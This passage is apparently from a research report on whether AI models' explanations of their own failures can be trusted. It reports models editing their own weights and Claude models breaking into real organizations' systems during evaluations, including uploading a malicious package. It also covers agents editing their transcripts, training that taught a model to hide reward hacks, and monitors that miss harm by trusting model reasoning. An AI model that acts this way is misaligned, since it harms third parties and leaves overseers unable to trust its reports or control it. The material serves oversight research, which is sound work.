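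Results are less consistent when agents have to form the diagnosis themselves. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier agents a budget of 16 hours and $500 to improve another model by writing training data for it. Across six benchmarks, the agents improved on their first valid attempt in 14 of 24 cases. But of the 23 searches that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended with a lower one. The agents repeatedly misdiagnosed what the model lacked. A developer who tests every version can keep the best one and avoid the later declines.

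### Letting a model edit its own weights

In fine-tuning, an algorithm calculates how to change each weight. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model choose the changes itself. They used four Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights (2B to 27B), and gave each one practice problems in mathematics with its own graded answers. On each turn, the model wrote a short rationale and took one of three actions:

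- run Python code, which could read and replace its weights;
- answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both;
- record its activations on texts of its choice.

Each session allowed 200 code runs and 20 runs of the network. The software switched off gradients, which ordinary training relies on, and blocked code that ran a training algorithm, loaded another model or went online. The model could not edit its input or output layers, or multiply a whole matrix by one number, which would act like changing the sampling temperature.

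The session ran on the original weights, and an edit affected only the test runs. The model saw its activations as tables of numbers, as an outside researcher would, so success did not require introspection. The software also helped with the first steps of diagnosis by reporting, before the first turn, how many answers were correct, how many ran out of tokens and how many of those ended in repetition. The model's instructions were to study its failed answers, find the components responsible, try changes of several strengths and keep an edit only if it helped on problems not used to choose it.

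### The paired test

To check an edit, the edited and original models answer the same problems with the same random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance element in word choice. Comparing them problem by problem removes differences in difficulty. For problem *i*, let *dᵢ* be the share of answers that are right with the edit minus the share that are right without it. For *m* problems:

average change = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) ÷ m

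standard error = √[ Σ(dᵢ − average change)² ÷ (m × (m − 1)) ]

The standard error estimates how far chance typically moves the average. Suppose four problems have changes of 0.5, 0, 1 and −0.5. The average change is 0.25, a gain of 25 percentage points, but the standard error is about 0.32. A gain smaller than its standard error is no real evidence that the edit helped.

### Repairing a damaged copy

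A model might fail to fix itself because it is bad at editing weights, or because no small edit would help. To distinguish these possibilities, Fan and colleagues created a fault they knew an edit could fix. In a copy of the 27B model, they replaced eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 of 64 with random numbers that had 200 times the spread of the matrix's usual values. The copy then solved none of the test problems. The undamaged model had to repair the copy, knowing only that some values were corrupt.

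The model first saw the copy's activations grow from layer to layer and wrongly attributed the damage to the earliest layers. One of its first edits, which capped unusually large weights, raised the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 31% to 69%. The model dropped that edit and compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and at most 162 times in the others. The model correctly identified the damaged matrix, in layer 30, but it also concluded that the damage was widespread. Its final edit capped large weights in that matrix and in 19 others.

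| Version of the 27B model | Text problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0.0% |
| Damaged, with the model's full repair | 33.0% |
| Damaged, with only the named matrix repaired | 55.0% |
| Damaged, with only the other 19 matrices changed | 0.5% |

The repair worked because of the correct part of the diagnosis, while the mistaken part lowered the score by 22 points. The model's tests did not reveal this because they compared the whole edit with a copy that solved nothing, so even a flawed repair looked very good. Testing each part separately would have exposed the mistake, and Fan and colleagues told the model to do this in later sessions.

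The repair also worked on tasks the model had not used to find it. On six sets of questions about images, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. The edit evidently removed much of the fault instead of fitting the practice problems.

Finding the fault required recognizing what mattered, but not privileged access, since any program that ranked the matrices by that ratio would have put the damaged one first. When the 9B model tried to repair a damaged copy of itself, its code printed the spread of values in each matrix, and the damaged one stood out by a factor of eight. The model did not mention this, and its repair failed.

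### Improving the undamaged model

The undamaged 27B model failed mainly because it often did not finish its answers. In one answer, it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. In a session that limited answers to 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of its practice answers hit the limit, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it failed to stop when it should.

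It again looked in the wrong place first. The activations behind finished and unfinished answers differed most in the late layers, so the model edited those. In one test, the edit repaired one answer and spoiled six. After eight runs of the network without success, the model guessed that the problem began earlier and moved to layer 8. There it used this edit:

new W = W − 0.05 × u uᵀ W

*W* is a matrix through which the layer writes its output, and *u* is the direction from the average activations of 20 finished answers to those of 20 unfinished ones. The edit reduces what the matrix writes in that direction by 5%. Results were better with the edit in all three tests. On 490 new problems with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.038).

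As a safeguard, Fan and colleagues then reserved 300 practice problems that the model could not see or use. After the model chose an edit, the software tested it once on 256 of these problems, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it. The table shows the first eight sessions, with changes in percentage points.

| Session | Edit | Change on reserved problems | Decision | Change on 490 new problems |
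|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise one setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +0.5 (not significant) |
| 2 | Subtract a measured direction in layer 63 | +6.6 | Submitted | +4.0 |
| 3, 4, 7 | None kept | Not tested | Withdrew | Not tested |
| 5 | Change a decay rate in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrew | Not tested |
| 6 | Change decay rates in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrew | Not tested |
| 8 | Raise one setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +6.6 |

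The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are much too large to be chance. The steady rise in accuracy over the eight sessions as each submitted edit replaced the one before, which Fan and colleagues also emphasize, could be chance. Every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one, and three results in random order would rise steadily one time in six. The average gain was about 1.4 points per session, counting withdrawals as zero. The reserved problems helped the model reject two useless edits but predicted the size of a gain only roughly, since the same +2.5 on them preceded both the smallest gain and the largest.

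### What the best edits changed

The edit in session 8 raised a setting that affects how quickly certain layers lose information about earlier text. The model's explanation was that losing this information faster would keep long reasoning from getting stuck. The test supports the edit but doesn't establish that the explanation is correct.

The published figures do show what kind of improvement it was. Accuracy is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the share of finished answers that are right:

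| | Answers that finished | Finished answers that were right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.4% | 86% | 57.2% |
| Session 2 edit | 71.2% | 86% | 61.3% |
| Session 8 edit | 73.9% | 86% | 63.8% |

The edited models finished more often, and their finished answers were right about as often as before. This resembles DeepSeek's gain from a new prompt in the experiment by Giummarra and colleagues, where most of the repaired problems had previously ended without a readable answer. Editing the weights has the advantage of adding nothing to the prompt. But all 490 problems came from the same collection as the practice problems, so this result doesn't show how the edit affects other tasks.

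Running out of tokens is also an unusually easy failure to study, because software can check every answer for it and fixing it raises the score. Sycophancy is harder, since each test would need several versions of the same conversation. Deception is harder still, because if the grader missed some lies, an edit that made the model's lies more convincing could pass the same test as one that made it honest.

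### Smaller models and the role of testing

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to rewrite one's own weights emerges with scale. When all four models worked on their own weights with the same limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, these were the results:

- The 2B model made no edit. About 90% of its code failed, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".
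- The 4B model added random noise to its weights. The edited version solved nothing in any of 17 tests, but the model kept adding changes and withdrew them only at the end.
- The 9B model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show any loss.
- The 27B model found that its edit helped on ten problems it had picked but not on a broader set of thirty, and withdrew it.

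So no model improved itself under those shared conditions. The 27B model succeeded in later sessions, where shorter answers allowed more tests. The repair task is better evidence for an effect of size, because all four models tried it with the same token limit and only the largest succeeded, but each size had just one session.

The session records suggest that the successes depended on testing. In both the repair and the layer 8 session, the model's first explanation was wrong, and test results led it to try something else. But testing was not enough on its own, as the 4B model's 17 failures show. The 27B model had better candidates to test because it measured its weights and activations before choosing an edit.

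We don't know how much those measurements contributed, because Fan and colleagues compared the edited models with the original and not with a control fix. One control would try randomly chosen layers, directions and strengths, with the same number of tests. A simple search might have found the edit in session 8, which added the same number to one setting in every layer of a certain type. Another control would give the same session to a different model of equal ability. The editor doesn't have to be the model that failed. Fan and colleagues cite a blog post by Takehi and colleagues in which a frontier model used a similar edit to reduce looping in a much smaller model.

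*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) included controls of this kind in an experiment on small neural networks, which are much simpler than language models. The system switches off or replaces parts of its own network, records the effects and learns to predict the effects of changes it hasn't tried. Tomaszewski calls this self-interventional learning. Scrambling which effect belonged to which change raised the average prediction error from 0.014 to 0.074, so the predictions depended on accurate records.

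Using the predictions to choose changes to the network also worked better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than a simpler method that relied directly on the recorded results. In a larger test with an image-recognition network, using predictions to choose repairs worked no better than trying out repairs directly with the same budget.

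## Relying on self-diagnosis in oversight

Developers can measure the effect of editing a prompt or a model's weights, but people who oversee AI systems often have to judge why a model acted as it did before anyone has run an experiment. The model's own account may be the first evidence they have. After an incident, investigators read the reasoning the model wrote at the time and question it. Before a release, safety teams want to know whether a model behaves well in tests only because it recognizes that it is being tested. AI systems also help build their successors, so one model's explanation of a failure can shape the training of the next. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that AI is automating some components of AI research while humans remain involved.

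Investigators of an AI failure may have little to go on besides the model's own words. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers.

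### A withdrawn explanation

Anthropic found similar incidents in its own records. It had given Claude models exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected, and they broke into real organizations' systems.

Anthropic first described three of these incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, citing the models' regular statements to that effect in their chain of thought. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added motivated reasoning to the explanation. In September, Anthropic withdrew the original claim in *An alignment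 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model kept writing that the internet was simulated.

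To test whether the model could recognize the evidence against this, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each of its tool calls, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%.

Anthropic also reran the models from chosen points in edited transcripts, which it calls resampling. This intervention tests the reasons the models gave.

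| Model | What it said | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated. | Add signs that it is real | The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company is real, but the exercise authorizes the attack. | Add a notice forbidding access | The share of runs that engaged with the company's system fell from 69% to 23%. |
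| An internal research model | The internet is a replica. | Begin its reasoning with a statement that the situation is real | The model stopped in 100% of runs, compared with 14% after a neutral opening. |

With the added signs, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. If it had attacked only because it was sure that nobody could get hurt, that much doubt should have held it back. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when it was told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

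Opus 4.7's account held up much better. Adding a domain record that showed a business several years old barely changed the model's behavior, as one would expect if it already knew the company was real. Clues about permission changed its behavior a lot. The model had identified a factor that affected its behavior, although it was wrong about having permission. When investigators asked who had authorized the attack, it conceded every time that nobody had.

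A third experiment suggested a cause other than the belief Mythos 5 professed. Anthropic inserted a reminder not to touch systems outside the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the transcript, but 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed it. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started. A reminder might also have less effect when it is further back in the transcript, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

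Anthropic did not find a single root cause in the models' training for their biased reasoning, but adding more tasks that teach appropriate limits helped. In some of these tasks, success is impossible and only accepting failure earns a reward. Anthropic trained a version with the extra tasks, starting from a checkpoint partway through Mythos 5's training. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the version with the extra tasks 2.8.

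The models' explanations therefore supplied hypotheses, one of which held up when tested. Anthropic still says that it trusts models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than resampling or interpretability tools, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two. That experience makes them easier to read but doesn't show that they are accurate, and Anthropic had based the claim it withdrew on written reasoning.

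### Diagnoses that nobody can check

When a fix is easy to test, a developer often doesn't need the model's diagnosis. For example, if Gemma attributes its error in the `randomNum` case to the parameter names, a developer can rename them and collect 30 new answers. The diagnosis saves some time in deciding what to try, but the developer could have tried several renamings without it.

Some oversight questions have no such test. If a model behaves well in every safety assessment, an auditor may want to know whether it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. To find out, the auditor would need a matching situation that the model believed was real. Removing signs of a test usually changes other things about the situation, and the model may remain suspicious anyway. Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. The newer models it tested in the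 simulation took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

One argument against relying on self-diagnosis in oversight is that overseers need a model's diagnosis most when they have no test to check it against, so they can't find out how accurate it is. When a test is available, they hardly need the diagnosis.

One reply is that if a model has correctly explained hundreds of failures that researchers could test, its explanation of one they can't test deserves some weight. People likewise trust a thermometer in a new place because it has agreed with other thermometers elsewhere.

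How much weight a model's self-diagnosis deserves depends on why its earlier diagnoses were right. Suppose a model names the true cause of 80% of testable failures, while another model reading the same transcripts names it for 75%. Most of the first model's record reflects skill at reading transcripts, which won't help when the suspected cause left no trace in the text. Only the 5-point difference might reflect information about its internal states. Without the second model's score, the first model's record is very weak evidence that it can diagnose hidden causes.

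A model's record of self-diagnosis must also come from cases similar to the one being diagnosed. The gains Hase and Potts achieved on planted cues barely carried over to related questions, although Karvonen and colleagues' more varied training transferred better. A model may also have a reason to misreport a suspicion or a hidden aim, but not to misreport how it misread a function.

An overseer learns more from a model's failures on checkable cases than from its successes. If a model can't identify which line of a prompt changed its answer, it is unlikely to be reliable about a state that the prompt doesn't mention. Identifying the line correctly is weaker evidence, because reporting on such a state is harder and the model may still fail at it.

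Random checks can help when diagnoses are difficult but possible to test. An auditor with 400 self-diagnoses could draw 40 at random and test only those. If 30 proved correct, the accuracy for the whole set would probably lie between about 60% and 86%. This estimate is valid only if the sample is random and the model can't tell which diagnoses the auditor will check. Random checks don't help with diagnoses that no experiment can test, because they can't be part of the tested sample.

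### How a self-report can mislead

A model can sincerely give a wrong account. The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether its internet connection was real, and wrongly concluded that it was not. When Anthropic replayed this stretch of the transcript, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

Monitors meant to catch such errors can make them too. One of Anthropic's monitors, a Claude model that reviews transcripts afterward, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

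Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would make them miss other incidents. In the internal research model's case, the same monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it was doing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would cover both cases but raise more false alarms.

Self-diagnosis can be biased in the model's favor. Blandfort and Pawar found that models forecast harmful behavior at rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The Mythos 5 interviews suggest that the expected audience also affects what a model admits. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read.

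Pressing Mythos 5 for consistency made matters worse. After the model admitted that its actions might cause real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

The timing of the question had an even larger effect. Shortly after Mythos 5 chose to upload the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems, but by the time it published the package, almost none did. An investigator who interviewed the model only once would have reached a very different view of what it knew depending on which of these points they chose.

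A model's bias toward its own work is a particular problem when it helps to build other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six recent models on ordinary tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. Tasks in an earlier round included graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

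A model with this preference could choose its own proposed fix over a better one from a person. It might also grade training data too generously if the data resemble what it would have written. This is an inference, since Epoch's tasks did not involve choosing fixes. Developers can guard against the risk with little effort by using measured failure rates to choose between fixes.

In a **deliberate misreport**, a model has the right information but gives a false account. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in these incidents, and no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Mythos 5's contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of one belief, but it would also contradict itself if its belief changed with the wording of the question.

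Henry quotes METR's finding that the agents in the OpenAI incident researched ways to "spoof, edit, or delete their own transcripts" because they thought a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations, all on a small scale, and METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Auditors should therefore check a transcript against logs the model can't edit before asking the model to explain it.

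Confession training and introspection adapters are meant to get models to admit things they would otherwise withhold. Their developers can measure success only where they already know what the model did, so they can't tell how well the methods work in cases where no one can check the model's account.

**Fixes that hide a failure.** A fix can remove the sign that overseers watch for and leave the problem in place. Imagine a coding agent that edits its tests and says it did so because it had permission to change the test file. Its developer locks the file, and the edits stop. The agent may now write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers without doing the work. The diagnosis was true and the fix worked as described, but the agent is still cheating in a way that a count of edited tests doesn't detect.

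A safety assessment can hide failures in a similar way once developers use it to judge fixes. Anthropic has added its simulation of the incidents to its pre-release tests. In that simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 appeared before the September assessment, so their lower rates are unlikely to come from fitting these scenarios. Later improvements will be weaker evidence, because developers could have chosen fixes that suit the scenarios.

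### Pressure that changes the report

Developers can also damage self-reports by accident. In Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's full report:

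| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who counted open discussion of shortcuts would have concluded that the penalty was working well. The solutions pointed the other way. If a 26% rise in suspicious features means 26% more reward hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that went unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46, roughly a fourfold increase:

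126 × 0.364 ÷ (100 × 0.112) ≈ 4.1

On the same assumption, the number of hacks the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, a drop of much less than 61%. The model may have discussed each hack more briefly, or the count of terms may not closely match the number of hacks.

Google also did a comparison run in which the penalty did not depend on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is the best evidence that penalizing the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the drop.

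Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. A penalty can teach a model to stop taking shortcuts or to stop mentioning them, and the second may be easier to learn. The model need not intend to deceive anyone, since training reinforces whichever change raises the score.

Prompts could create the same problem. If a developer tells an agent never to discuss workarounds, the agent will probably report fewer of them even if it uses just as many. A drop in admissions is evidence of improvement only if an independent count of the failures also drops.

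Even without such pressure, written reasoning may become less informative to overseers because models may leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

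### Translating activations instead of asking

A natural-language autoencoder offers another way to learn what a model is processing. Instead of asking the model, an auditor records its activations and has the autoencoder describe them in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the target model:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
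3. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

In symbols, if *h* is the activation, *V* the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor, training reduces:

error = distance between h and R(V(h))

Anthropic explains that researchers can't directly check a description of an activation because they don't know what the activation encodes. Instead, they can score how well the activation can be reconstructed from the description. Reconstruction should be harder when the description leaves out important information.

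A low reconstruction error doesn't prove that the description is true, because training does not explicitly reward the verbalizer for being readable or faithful. The two copies could learn to use a phrase to signal something other than its ordinary meaning, and the reconstruction would still succeed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool's descriptions became more informative during training. When automated agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, those with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The researchers also used the tool in the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, where they found unspoken awareness of being tested and checked that finding with other methods. These results are better than those of Karvonen and colleagues, who found that such tools did not help an outside model predict which prompt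 edits would change behavior.

The incident review shows how hard a single description can be to interpret. At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, but according to the autoencoder's description, a real one had loaded. Of 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) came with a description suggesting that it was real. This may reflect unspoken doubt or how realistic the pages were. The 19% is difficult to judge without the rate for pages that really were simulated.

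Using an interpretability tool, Anthropic also found descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" for 4% of Mythos 5's reassuring answers. Anthropic notes that the tool may only have been describing the text, because the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic required such descriptions to appear in at least three of five repeated runs, which reduces random errors but does not resolve this ambiguity. It called the interpretability evidence weak and did not base its conclusions on it.

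By December, Lindsey was reporting that translating activations into text was proving workable and that Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. For now, a description from an autoencoder is useful in much the same way as an answer from the model, in that it can suggest a possible cause, which investigators then have to test by other means. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

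### Testing a self-diagnosis as a hypothesis

An overseer can make use of a self-diagnosis without trusting it. The steps below apply to any failure that someone can count.

1. **Turn the diagnosis into a prediction.** Before running anything, write down which change should reduce the failure, and which related change should have no effect if the diagnosis is right.
2. **Compare it with a control fix.** Its author should not have seen the failures or the diagnosis.
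3. **Use a held-out test.** Run both fixes enough times to detect a difference that matters.
4. **Ask a second diagnostician.** Give the same records to an equally capable model from another developer and test its prescription too.
5. **Check for side effects.** Measure other behavior that the fix could affect, and count failures independently of the model's reports.

Suppose a coding agent cheats on some tasks and attributes the cheating to an instruction to "make the tests pass". It recommends replacing this with an instruction to write a correct program. A developer runs the agent with each instruction on the same 400 held-out tasks, and reviewers inspect the finished code for cheating.

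| | Tasks with cheating | Cheating that the agent did not mention |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 120 | 12 |
| Agent's own fix | 48 | 24 |
| Control fix | 72 | 18 |
| Second model's fix | 44 | 11 |

The agent's fix cut cheating from 30% to 12%, and the control fix cut it to 18%. The diagnosis accounts for the 6-point difference, which is too large to attribute easily to chance. The second model's fix did about as well, so there is no sign that the agent used privileged access. A developer would choose between these two fixes by the last column. Under the agent's fix, total cheating fell, but the cheating it didn't mention doubled. A developer who relied on the agent's admissions would see cheating drop from 108 tasks to 24 and miss that increase.

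Anthropic's review gave the incident transcripts to nine models and asked whether the reasoning in them was biased, which is close to getting a second diagnosis. Mythos 5 called the reasoning in its own transcript biased about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so nearly every time. Mythos 5 found bias in the internal research model's transcript only about 37% of the time, so its reluctance was not limited to its own conduct. An auditor who uses this method should also include transcripts with sound reasoning and count how often the models wrongly call it biased.

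Side effects are easy to miss even when a developer looks for them. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of the tasks that teach appropriate limits, and one without them, because it worried that the tasks made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake, and no longer thinks they were a major cause of the laziness. A gap within normal variation is weak evidence of either harm or safety, and a larger test before the release might have settled the question.

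The steps above don't apply to a diagnosis that nobody can test, such as a model's denial that it suspected an assessment. Overseers can still look for safeguards that work whether or not the diagnosis is true. Anthropic believes that isolating the exercises from the internet, as it had intended, would have prevented all four incidents. Isolation would have worked whether Mythos 5 thought the internet was simulated, doubted it, or knew it was real.
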